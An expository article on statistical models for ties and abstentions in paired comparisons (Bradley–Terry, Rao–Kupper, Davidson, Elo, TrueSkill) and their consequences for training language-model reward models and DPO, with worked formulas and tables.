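# Ties and Abstentions in Learning from Paired Comparisons

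## How do choices between two answers become scores, and where does a tie fit?

A paired comparison is a judgement between two items, such as which of two soft drinks tastes better or which of two chatbot answers is more useful. People find this easier than ranking a long list, and since the 1920s psychologists and statisticians have developed ways to turn many such judgements into one numerical score per item. Developers of language models now use the same methods to train their systems on human preferences. The standard methods assume that the judge always picks one of the two items, but judges often decline to. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed language models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly 30–40% of the votes in each of three datasets from the site are draws.

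*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreement between annotators in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 answer pairs. In one prompt from the dataset, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer discusses the factors to consider, such as style, in 356 words, while the other is 53 words long and leaves the matter to personal taste. The dataset's annotators disagreed about this pair. Suppose another labeller reads both answers and replies "about the same".

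The usual formula for such data, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r. The first answer wins with probability σ(r_1 − r_2) and the second with probability σ(r_2 − r_1), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. These two probabilities add up to 1 whatever the scores are, so the model leaves no probability for "about the same".

### Scores as noisy perceptions

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone attributed the fact that a person shown the same two items on different occasions does not always choose the same one to fluctuating perception. In his model, each item has a fixed position on a scale, but on any one occasion the judge perceives it somewhat above or below that position, and picks whichever item seems higher. Thurstone gave these perceptions a normal distribution. In the simplest version, his Case V, every item has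 the same amount of noise. The distance between two items, in standard deviations of that noise, is then √2 times the normal deviate that matches the observed proportion of wins. A win rate of 73% has a deviate of 0.61, so the items lie 0.87 standard deviations apart.

The model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 assigns each item a positive strength λ, and item i beats item j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j). Bradley, who came to the subject through taste and smell testing, credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with having the same formula for chess players in the 1920s (*Paired Comparisons*, Bradley, 1982). *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many derivations, including one from Thurstone's model with a different noise distribution.

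Write r_i for the score of item i, d = r_i − r_j for the score gap, and λ_i = e^(r_i) for the strength. Let the judge perceive item i at r_i plus a random error from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail upwards than downwards. The probability that the perception falls below a value x is then

F_i(x) = exp(−λ_i e^(−x)).

Item i wins if its perception lands at some x while that of item j lands lower. Summing over every possible x gives

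P(i beats j) = ∫ F_j(x) F_i′(x) dx = ∫ λ_i e^(−x) exp(−(λ_i + λ_j) e^(−x)) dx = λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j).

The last step substitutes u = e^(−x), which leaves the integral of a plain exponential. Dividing top and bottom by λ_i gives

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d).

Each choice of noise can be motivated by an assumption about how sensations arise. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution tends to the normal distribution, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest of those stimuli, its distribution is often Gumbel, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. The two models fit real data about equally well, so the choice between them hardly matters in practice.

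Both kinds of noise are continuous, so two perceptions have zero probability of being exactly equal, and even the smallest perceived advantage counts as a win. Thurstone thought this rule was probably not quite right for very small perceived differences, and he restricted his law to experiments that allow no "equal" judgements. Bradley likewise wrote his likelihood for data without ties. Statisticians have had models with a separate tie outcome since the 1960s, but researchers training language models adopted the version without one.

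### From counts of wins to a trained model

In practice the scores are unknown and the choices are known. Let w_ij be the number of times item i beat item j. The log-likelihood of a set of scores is

ℓ(r) = Σ_(i<j) [ w_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + w_ji log σ(r_j − r_i) ],

and the fitted scores are those that make it as large as possible. Give one answer a score of 1.5 and another 0.5, so that d = 1. Their strengths are 4.48 and 1.65, and the first wins 4.48/6.13, or about 73%, of the time. To go the other way, suppose the first answer wins 73 of 100 comparisons. The slope of the log-likelihood in d is 73 − 100σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = 0.73, so the estimate is d = log(73/27) ≈ 0.99. If 30 of the 100 labellers had said "about the same", neither count of wins would have had room for them.

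Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would fit just as well, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two judges can therefore make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

A chatbot can write endlessly many answers, so a list with one score for each would be useless. A reward model is a neural network that computes the score r(x, y) from the prompt x and the answer y, and can therefore score answers that nobody has compared. Developers collect pairs in which a labeller chose y_w over y_l, and adjust the network to make the average of this loss small:

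L = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

This is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) still describes this two-stage procedure as the standard approach. Each training example needs a winner and a loser, which a tie does not have.

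Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with a known result about the language model that best balances reward against the drift penalty. It gives an answer the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The Z term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives

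L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

The language model's own log-probability ratios, multiplied by β, now serve as the scores. The likelihood underneath is still Bradley–Terry, with two outcomes.

### Why the size of the gap matters

Ranking two answers requires only the sign of d, but the formula for the best language model also uses its size. The ratio of the higher-scored answer's probability to the other's is e^(d/β) times what it was in the reference model. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies this ratio by 2.7, and a gap of 0.5 multiplies it by 148. A spurious gap between two equally good answers therefore steers the language model towards one of them for no reason.

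Zhang and colleagues measured how large such gaps are. On pairs that most annotators had called ties, Bradley–Terry reward models still gave the higher-scoring answer an average win probability of 0.58 to 0.76, depending on the model and the data. On pairs with a clear human preference, the range was 0.67 to 0.84. Some excess over 0.5 is unavoidable because the average always uses the higher-scoring answer's probability. Even so, a probability of 0.58 means a score gap of 0.32, which at β = 0.1 is a factor of 25.

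The gap measures how reliably labellers prefer one answer, which *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out is different from how strongly they prefer it. An answer that only corrects one spelling mistake in its rival might win nearly every time, and so earn a large gap for a trivial improvement. A similar effect appears in the 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes analysed in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026). Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores predict, presumably because voters compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ.

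Some developers therefore also ask labellers how strong each preference is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) recorded this on a scale from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better"). Multiplying each pair's loss by that number raised their reward model's score from 91.5 to 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the right answer. Subtracting the number from the gap inside σ, which requires a wider gap for a stronger preference, left the score at 91.5.

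### How much one choice reveals

Fisher information measures how precisely one observation pins down an unknown parameter. It is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood at the true parameter value. For a single choice, let y = 1 if item i wins and y = 0 if it loses. The slope in d is y − σ(d). Since y is a coin flip with probability σ(d), the variance of that slope is

I(d) = σ(d)(1 − σ(d)).

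After n independent comparisons of the same pair, the variance of the estimated gap is roughly 1/(n I(d)), so doubling the information per comparison, I(d), halves the number of labels needed for a given precision.

| Score gap d | Win probability σ(d) | Fisher information I(d) | Standard error of d after 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.31 |
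| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.47 |

Thurstone had already warned that observed proportions of .99 and .55 are not equally reliable. In the Bradley–Terry model, a choice carries 25 times as much information about the gap d between two scores when the proportion is .55 as when it is .99. This information peaks at 0.25, when d = 0. The most informative pairs are therefore the ones labellers find hardest to choose between and are most tempted to call "about the same".

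### What a labeller may mean by not choosing

That reply can mean several things. The labeller may find the two answers equally good or equally bad, or may suspect a difference too small to see. The labeller may also be unable to judge, as when both answers are proofs in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Some people just skip the question.

In a decisive comparison, the labeller chooses an item. A tie is a reply that neither item is better, for whatever reason, and includes "equally good", "equally bad" and "I see no difference". An abstention is a refusal or inability to give a label, and includes "cannot tell" and "skip". A labeller who abstains, unlike one who reports a tie, has made no judgement about the pair.

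Cattelan's example data contain both ties and missing answers. Researchers showed 303 students in Vienna 15 pairs of foreign universities and asked which university in each pair they would prefer for a semester abroad. Between Paris and Milan, 121 chose Paris, 59 chose Milan, 32 had no preference and 91 overlooked the question. The 32 replies are some evidence that the two universities are close in appeal, but the 91 blanks are not. An analyst who counted both groups as ties would have 123 ties and a much closer contest than the students reported.

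Chatbot Arena lets voters choose "both are bad" as well as a tie. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models a "both are bad" vote as a judgment that even the better answer falls below the voter's standard. Bradley–Terry scores cannot express this judgment about the level of the answers, and the vote leaves open whether one answer is less bad than the other. The paper's data support this reading. In votes on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, on a mean of 17.1%, while the share of ties held steady. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend either. Voters had become stricter without changing their minds about which model was better. A "both are bad" vote still counts as a tie under the definition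 above, since the voter has judged the pair and named no winner, but it is weak evidence that d is near zero.

An analyst who keeps the two-outcome likelihood can drop ties, split them, or force a choice. Splitting counts each tie as half a win for each side, as Cattelan does with the students' "no preference" replies in a first analysis. Forcing means giving the labeller no tie option. Wang and colleagues chose forcing to stop annotators from staying neutral. Their screen offered six grades of preference and "Neither response is valid", but no "equally good", though annotators could skip a task they were unable to rate. Near-equal pairs still led to disagreement between annotators. When the team averaged the most similar labels for each pair and rounded the result, 22% of the samples came out at zero, and the team dropped them.

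## How does a threshold of perception produce ties?

The models of Thurstone and of Bradley and Terry can produce ties if the judge states a preference only when the perceived difference between two items reaches some minimum size. William Glenn developed this idea in his dissertation, *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959). He observed that judges often cannot express a real preference, yet the methods of the day dropped ties, split them, assigned them at random or forced a choice. His method assumes that a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference lies between −t and t, where t is the threshold.

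### Three outcomes from one threshold

Let d be the true score gap between items i and j, and let the judge perceive it as D = d + e, where e is a random error with a distribution symmetric about zero. Call the threshold α. The judge picks i if D is above α, picks j if D is below −α, and otherwise reports a tie. Write F(x) for the probability that the error is below x. Item i wins when e exceeds α − d, which by symmetry has probability F(d − α). Swapping the items gives F(−d − α) for item j, and ties take the rest:

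P(i beats j) = F(d − α)

P(j beats i) = F(−d − α)

P(tie) = F(d + α) − F(d − α).

Ties are most common between equal items and become rare as the gap grows.

Glenn and H. A. David published this extension of Thurstone's model, with normal errors, in 1960. One can estimate its parameters almost by hand. The share of comparisons that i wins or ties estimates F(α + d), and the share that j wins or ties estimates F(α − d). When both shares are converted to normal deviates, half the sum of the deviates estimates α and half their difference estimates d.

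*A Comparison of Two Scaling Procedures in Paired-Comparison Experiments Involving Ties* (Weng, 1960), a thesis that Glenn guided, applied the method to tests of food and of colour tiles. In one food test with 98 judgements per pair, 45 favoured product A, 39 favoured product B and 14 were ties. Adding the ties to each product's count gives shares of 59/98 and 53/98, with deviates of 0.26 and 0.10. Half the sum of the deviates gives a threshold of about 0.18, and half their difference gives a gap of about 0.08, both in standard deviations of the perceived gap. The average threshold over the test's three pairs is 0.163, at which two equally liked products would tie 13% of the time. The observed shares of ties were 14%, 12% and 11%.

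Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 has logistic errors. Their argument, as Chen, Yang and colleagues recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), was that a judge's senses may not be sharp enough to detect a small difference. They therefore took the integral behind the Bradley–Terry probability and shifted its lower limit by a "threshold of sensory perception". The error is now the difference between two Gumbel errors, so F is the logistic function σ. Item i wins with probability σ(d − α). With θ = e^α and λ = e^r, the three probabilities become

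P(i beats j) = λ_i/(λ_i + θλ_j)

P(j beats i) = λ_j/(λ_j + θλ_i)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)λ_iλ_j / [(λ_i + θλ_j)(λ_j + θλ_i)].

To win, an item in effect has to beat a rival θ times as strong as the real one. The three probabilities sum to one. Over their common denominator, the numerators are θλ_i² + λ_iλ_j, θλ_j² + λ_iλ_j and (θ² − 1)λ_iλ_j, which add up to θλ_i² + θλ_j² + (θ² + 1)λ_iλ_j, the expanded denominator. At θ = 1 the probability of a tie is zero and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Two equal items each win with probability 1/(θ + 1) and tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1).

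With θ = 3, the threshold is log 3, or about 1.10, and equal items tie half the time:

| Score gap d | Item i wins | Tie | Item j wins | Item i wins under Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.711 | 0.246 | 0.043 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.870 | 0.114 | 0.016 | 0.953 |

At d = 1, item i is 2.72 times as strong as item j but wins 4.35 times as often. This mismatch led Davidson to propose a different model in 1970.

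The threshold affects the replies only through its size relative to the noise. Doubling the scores, the errors and the threshold together would not change the probabilities. A high θ can therefore come from cautious labellers or from unusually steady perceptions.

### Estimating the scores and the threshold together

Beside the win counts w_ij, let t_ij be the number of times i and j tied, and T the total number of ties. The tie probability equals θ² − 1 times the product of the two win probabilities, so the log-likelihood simplifies to

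ℓ = Σ_(i≠j) s_ij log[λ_i/(λ_i + θλ_j)] + T log(θ² − 1), where s_ij = w_ij + t_ij.

Each tie counts in the sum as a full win for both sides. As θ rises, the sum falls and the last term grows, and the estimate of θ balances these two effects.

The counts for a single pair determine d and θ directly. Suppose that 48 of 100 labellers choose the first answer, 11 choose the second and 41 report a tie. Matching the two win probabilities to these shares gives d − log θ = log(48/52) = −0.08 and −d − log θ = log(11/89) = −2.09, so d ≈ 1.01 and θ ≈ 2.96. Because two parameters can reproduce the counts of any one pair, testing the threshold requires several pairs that share one θ.

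With many items there is no such formula. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, solves the problem by minorization–maximization. The difficulty lies in the terms −log(λ_i + θλ_j), which tangle the parameters together. The curve −log x lies above each of its tangent lines, so Hunter replaces every such term by its tangent at the current estimates. The resulting function touches the log-likelihood there and lies below it elsewhere. Any step that raises the substitute therefore raises the log-likelihood too. Maximizing the substitute over the strengths, and then over θ, gives the updates

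λ_i ← Σ_(j≠i) s_ij / Σ_(j≠i) [ s_ij/(λ_i + θλ_j) + θs_ji/(λ_j + θλ_i) ]

θ ← T/A + √(1 + (T/A)²), with A = Σ_(i≠j) s_ij λ_j/(λ_i + θλ_j).

The algorithm repeats the two updates until the values settle. Rao and Kupper had already suggested the first update but did not examine whether it converges.

If two items have won 25 times each and tied 50 times, their strengths stay equal, and the threshold parameter θ moves from a starting value of 2 to 2.41, 2.65 and 2.79 on its way to 3. Such shrinking steps are typical, and *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) shows that MM algorithms converge at essentially the same rate as gradient descent. One can also fix θ in advance. Chen and colleagues, who build the model into DPO, set it to 3, assuming that equal answers tie half the time.

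Hunter proved that the algorithm reaches a unique best estimate if the data meet two conditions. First, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. Otherwise the likelihood may keep rising as one group's scores grow without limit. Second, there must be at least one tie, because without ties the likelihood is highest at θ = 1, the edge of the permitted range. Hunter left open whether both conditions are necessary. For problematic data, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2004) gives algorithms that find the outcomes to which maximum likelihood assigns a probability of exactly 0 or 1. No algorithm can recover a threshold from forced choices, because labellers without a tie option give the same replies regardless of which pairs they would have called ties.

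### Graded replies and drawn games

A scale with replies such as "slightly better" needs only more thresholds. Agresti's *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (1992) places cutpoints along the perceived gap, and the reply depends on which cutpoints the perception falls between. With three replies, this cumulative-link model reduces to the Rao–Kupper model when errors are logistic and to the Glenn–David model when they are normal. An earlier paper, *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986), also treats models with ties as special cases of a model for strength of preference.

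In Agresti's example, 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in pairs on a seven-grade scale. Assuming logistic errors, he estimated the cutpoints at 0.37, 0.83 and 2.40 on either side of zero. In this model, a perceived gap below 0.37 produced "no preference", one between 0.37 and 0.83 a mild preference, one between 0.83 and 2.40 a moderate preference, and anything larger a strong one. The model fitted the data well, though many counts were small.

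With these cutpoints, about 18% of the secretaries' replies about two equally good ribbons would have been "no preference", 21% mild, 44% moderate and 17% strong. A single strong preference is therefore poor evidence of a large difference in quality. The grades are also unevenly spaced, with the moderate band more than three times as wide as the mild one. Numbering the grades 1, 2 and 3 would assume even spacing, and estimating the cutpoints avoids that assumption.

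An analyst can also merge neighbouring grades in this model. Counting mild preferences as ties removes the cutpoint at 0.37 and makes 0.83 the threshold, which raises θ from 1.45 to 2.29 but leaves the scores being estimated the same. The number of replies that count as ties therefore depends partly on how the answer options are presented.

The same mathematics describes draws in games, where no judge is involved. Microsoft's TrueSkill system rates players on its Xbox Live gaming service. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, give each player a normally distributed performance around a fixed skill, with standard deviation β. Two players draw if their performances differ by no more than a draw margin ε. Between equally skilled players the probability of a draw is

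P(draw) = 2Φ(ε/(√2 β)) − 1,

where Φ is the normal distribution function. This is the Glenn–David model with a threshold of ε/(√2 β).

Herbrich and colleagues set the margin ε from the share of games that end in a draw, rather than estimating it jointly with the skills. They choose the ε that would give this share between equal players. For a draw rate of 30.3%, the margin is 0.39 standard deviations of the performance difference. This method tends to set the margin too low, because the overall draw rate includes many games between unequal players, who draw less often than equals.

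Herbrich and colleagues also note that draws of this kind are not transitive. If three performances are 0, 0.8 and 1.6 and the margin is 1, the first draws with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first. Similarly, a labeller can find A about as good as B, and B about as good as C, but prefer C to A without having made a mistake.

### Does one threshold fit every labeller and pair?

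One objection to the threshold model is that some labellers are more cautious than others and some pairs are harder to tell apart. In an early test, Weng checked the model's fit in 16 experiments, using a criterion that rejects a correct model one time in ten, and the version with normal errors failed in seven. The threshold did not cause all of these failures. In one colour experiment the judges chose level B over level A by 69 to 5 and level C over A by 56 to 11, which suggests that B ranks highest, but they chose C over B by 43 to 29, and no choice of threshold can remove that inconsistency.

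The Viennese students' comparisons of foreign universities are a cleaner case. Cattelan fitted a normal model with one threshold to their replies and estimated the threshold at 0.153, with a standard error of 0.007. The scores were almost the same as those she had obtained by splitting the ties. In the fitted model, Milan scores 0.09 below Barcelona and 0.08 below St. Gallen, so the model predicts about 37 "no preference" replies from the 303 students for each pair. The students gave 67 such replies for Milan and Barcelona, and 28 for Milan and St. Gallen.

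The same students judged both pairs, so a difference in caution between labellers cannot explain this. The threshold may depend on the pair. Or Milan and Barcelona may appeal to the same students, so that each student sees little difference between them, while students disagree more about whether Milan or St. Gallen is better. The average gaps would then be similar but the noise would differ, and a threshold fixed in absolute terms would produce more ties in the less noisy pair.

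In *TrueSkill Through Time*, Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues (2008) analysed 3.5 million chess games played between 1850 and 2006. Draws became much more common over that period, were more frequent among stronger players, and varied considerably from player to player. The team therefore gave each player a draw margin that could change from year to year. In their model, a player had to outperform the opponent by the opponent's margin to win.

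They compared models by log-evidence, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to all the results, where higher is better. A baseline with the same win, draw and loss probabilities for every game scored −4.23 million. Skill ratings with one fixed margin raised this to −3.95 million, and personal margins raised it to −3.66 million. Letting the margin vary by player improved the fit slightly more than adding the ratings had. It also changed the ratings. Boris Spassky was the best of the plotted players at forcing draws, and his skill rating under the fixed margin had included part of that ability.

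Cattelan describes extensions for human judges, developed by Ulf Böckenholt and colleagues. One sorts consumers into classes with different scores and thresholds. Another uses the same scores for everyone but lets the threshold depend on a person's characteristics and a random personal component. Robert Henery, who ranked chess players, let the threshold depend on the items being compared.

Differences between labellers matter even when only the scores are of interest. Suppose half the labellers never report ties and the other half have θ = 7. Between equal answers, 37.5% of replies will be ties, the same as if everyone had θ = 2.2. At a true gap of 2, however, the mixed group's tie rate is 23%, while it would be 17% if everyone had θ = 2.2. An analyst who holds θ at 2.2 would attribute the extra ties to a smaller gap and estimate it at about 1.6, and collecting more labels would not correct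 the error.

Treating repeated judgements by the same person as independent also makes the results look more certain than they are. Agresti had 53 students compare Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi in all three pairs, and analysed their graded replies with a related model. The test statistic for any difference between the drinks was 7.79 when he treated the replies as independent, above the usual 5% cut-off of 5.99, but 3.41 when he allowed for dependence between replies from the same student.

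## How does Davidson's model produce ties, and why does the difference matter?

The statistician Roger Davidson designed his 1970 model to remove the Rao–Kupper model's mismatch between the ratio of strengths and the ratio of wins. He derived its formulas from two requirements for the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie, without using a threshold of perception.

### From two requirements to three formulas

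Davidson required that the odds between the two wins equal the ratio of the strengths:

P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) = λ_i/λ_j.

Chen and colleagues recount that he took this from the choice axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The axiom implies that a person choosing from a set of items picks item i with probability equal to its strength, λ_i, divided by the sum of all the strengths in the set. Adding another item shrinks the probabilities of all the others by the same factor, so the odds between any two of them stay the same. Davidson treated the tie as an added item, so giving labellers a tie button should reduce both items' wins by the same proportion.

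He also required that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(tie) = ν √[P(i beats j) P(j beats i)].

The parameter ν controls how common ties are, and ν = 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. The condition on the odds means that the win probabilities are kλ_i and kλ_j for some common factor k. The tie probability is then kν√(λ_iλ_j). Since the three must add up to 1, k is one over the sum of the three weights:

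P(i beats j) = λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j + ν√(λ_iλ_j))

P(j beats i) = λ_j / (λ_i + λ_j + ν√(λ_iλ_j))

P(tie) = ν√(λ_iλ_j) / (λ_i + λ_j + ν√(λ_iλ_j)).

For example, two answers with scores of 1.5 and 0.5 have strengths of 4.48 and 1.65. The geometric mean of these strengths is 2.72, so with ν = 2 the tie has a weight of 5.44. Dividing the two strengths and the tie's weight by their total of 11.57 gives a 38.7% chance that the first answer wins, a 14.3% chance that the second wins, and a 47.0% chance of a tie.

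Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out that the geometric mean has the same unit as the strengths, which makes ν a pure number. Doubling every strength therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. An arithmetic mean would also have this property, but it would make ties equally common in every pair, however unequal the items. With the geometric mean, ties are most common between equal items, at a rate of ν/(2 + ν), and become rarer as the strengths diverge, because the geometric mean shrinks relative to their sum.

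Some papers write 2ν where the formulas above have ν, so their ν = 1 is ν = 2 here. In their notation, equal items tie at a rate of ν/(1 + ν). Other authors call the parameter δ or κ.

Dividing all three weights by √(λ_iλ_j) shows that only the gap matters:

P(i beats j) : P(tie) : P(j beats i) = e^(d/2) : ν : e^(−d/2).

The odds of a tie against a loss and the odds of a win against a tie are both proportional to e^(d/2). Statisticians call this type of model an adjacent-categories model. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) notes that Davidson's model is the three-outcome version, just as the Rao–Kupper model is the three-outcome version of Agresti's cumulative-link model.

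Merging grades affects cumulative-link and adjacent-categories models differently. In a cumulative-link model, counting mild preferences as ties only widens the threshold. In an adjacent-categories model with five grades, the two mild preferences have weights proportional to e^h and e^(−h), where h is proportional to the gap. Adding them to the tie gives a combined weight that grows with the size of the gap, whereas the tie in Davidson's model has the constant weight ν. Replies that fit the five-grade model would therefore no longer fit Davidson's model after the merger.

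### Wins plus half the ties

Let q_i be item i's points, meaning its wins plus half its ties. Let n_ij be the number of times labellers compared i and j, and T the total number of ties. The log-likelihood is

ℓ = Σ_i q_i r_i + T log ν − Σ_(i<j) n_ij log(λ_i + λ_j + ν√(λ_iλ_j)).

The half comes from the square root, which makes a tie contribute log ν + ½(r_i + r_j). The log-likelihood is a sum of parameters multiplied by totals from the data, plus a term that does not involve the replies, so the model belongs to the exponential family and the totals q_i and T are its sufficient statistics. An analyst who knows these totals and how many times each pair was compared can compute the estimates without the individual replies.

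Setting the slope in r_i to zero gives

q_i = Σ_j n_ij [P(i beats j) + ½P(tie)].

The fitted model thus reproduces every item's points exactly, and the same step for ν shows that it also reproduces the total number of ties. If every pair of items meets equally often, the fitted scores rank the items by points, whatever the value of ν. Davidson pointed out that the Rao–Kupper model does not always do this.

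A Bradley–Terry model with split ties uses the same points as Davidson's model but estimates strengths differently. It solves q_i = Σ_j n_ij σ(r_i − r_j), which differs from Davidson's equation only on the right side. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, gives an example with two chess players. If one wins 48 games, loses 24 and draws none, the estimated strength ratio is 2 under either model. If the same player wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32, the points are still 48 to 24, so splitting the ties still gives a ratio of 2, or a log-ratio gap of 0.69. Davidson's model gives ν = 32/√(32 × 8) = 2 and a ratio of 32/8 = 4, or a gap of 1.39. The Rao–Kupper gap for these results is 0.93.

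### Should ties pull the scores together?

In the second set of results, Davidson's estimate of the gap depends only on the 32 wins and 8 losses. H. A. David, who had worked with Glenn on the threshold model, questioned this property, and Edwards agrees with him. A record of 15 wins to 4 suggests a clear difference in strength, but less so if a long run of draws came before each win.

The objection is strongest for a pair on its own, where ν can be set to fit any number of ties, and weaker when many pairs share one ν. Suppose the rest of a large dataset holds ν at 1, so that equal items tie a third of the time. The pair with 32 ties in 72 comparisons then has more ties than the model predicts for a gap of 1.39, and the estimated gap falls to 1.04. Ties in Davidson's model are therefore evidence of closeness when they are unusually common for the dataset.

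Edwards tried replacing the condition on the odds. His alternative model keeps the geometric-mean rule for ties but sets the ratio of strengths equal to the ratio of expected points, with a tie worth half a point to each side. When three players meet each other equally often, fitting all the parameters together can produce strengths that contradict the order of their points. Edwards therefore recommends estimating the strengths first, with each tie counted as half a win, and then holding them fixed while estimating ν.

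The disagreement is largely about what a strength should measure. Davidson's ratio of strengths gives the odds that one item beats the other when they don't tie, while Edwards's gives the ratio in which they split the points. Either can be useful for ranking, but they produce gaps of different sizes between items, which matters when a language model is trained on the scores.

### One comparison as two

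At ν = 2 the denominator in Davidson's formulas is a perfect square, λ_i + λ_j + 2√(λ_iλ_j) = (√λ_i + √λ_j)². Taking the square root of a strength halves the score, so the formulas become

P(i beats j) = σ(d/2)²

P(tie) = 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2)

P(j beats i) = σ(−d/2)².

These are the probabilities for two independent Bradley–Terry comparisons, each with half the gap. Item i wins overall if it wins both comparisons, and the result is a tie if each item wins one. For the gap of 1 in the earlier example, σ(0.5) = 0.622, so item i wins overall with probability 0.622² = 38.7%, as found above.

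This identity shows what the Elo rating system assumes about draws. After each chess game, the system changes a player's rating in proportion to the difference between the points scored and the points expected, with a draw counting as half a point. It has no formula for the probability of a draw. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (Szczecinski and Djebbi, 2019) showed that this update is a gradient step on the likelihood of the two-comparison model. Elo's method therefore fits a model in which equal players draw half their games. Under this model, a player with a 200-point rating lead has an expected score of 0.76 and would win 58% of games, draw 36% and lose 6%.

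Szczecinski and Djebbi's own algorithm is as simple to run as Elo's, but it uses the expected score from Davidson's model with an adjustable ν, so it can match a particular sport's draw rate. *FIFA ranking* (2022) applies the same analysis to the Elo-type system FIFA uses to rank national football teams. At ν = 2, the expected score is σ(d/2), which is Elo's curve on a doubled scale, so splitting the ties in the example above gave 0.69, exactly half of Davidson's 1.39. At other positive values of ν, no single factor converts one set of gaps into the other.

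### How far apart are the two models?

With θ = 3 and ν = 2, equal items tie half the time in both models. The models' predictions diverge as the gap between the items grows. The log-odds in the last two columns are for decisive comparisons only.

| Score gap d | Davidson: i wins | Davidson: tie | Davidson: j wins | Rao–Kupper: tie | Davidson log-odds | Rao–Kupper log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
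| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 | 0.415 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.072 | 0.246 | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 0.668 | 0.298 | 0.033 | 0.114 | 3.00 | 3.98 |

The two models diverge partly because their gaps are in different units. For small gaps at θ = 3, the Rao–Kupper log-odds of a win against a loss are about 1.5 times the gap, whereas Davidson's equal the gap, so the same replies produce smaller gaps under Rao–Kupper. For the earlier counts of 48 wins, 11 losses and 41 ties, the Rao–Kupper gap was 1.01, while Davidson's is log(48/11) = 1.47, with ν = 1.78. At β = 0.1, the extra 0.47 multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities in the best language model by about 100. A developer could compensate by changing β if the factor were constant, but it falls from 1.5 for small gaps to 1.33 at a Rao–Kupper gap of 3.

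To compare the models' tie rates fairly, we have to hold the odds among decisive comparisons fixed. When one item wins 4.35 times as often as the other, the Rao–Kupper model predicts 41.5% ties and Davidson's predicts 43.8%. When it wins 16.5 times as often, the predictions are 24.6% and 31.7%. Lopsided pairs are therefore better for telling the models apart. Even if we knew the odds and the tie rate of equal items exactly, we would need about 1,900 comparisons to separate the first two predictions by two standard errors, but only about 150 to separate the second two.

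This test needs only the counts. In Davidson's model, the number of ties in a pair divided by the square root of w_ij w_ji should be about ν for every pair. In the Rao–Kupper model, the share of ties divided by the product of the two win shares should be about θ² − 1 for every pair. An analyst can compare the models by checking which quantity varies less as the pairs become more unequal.

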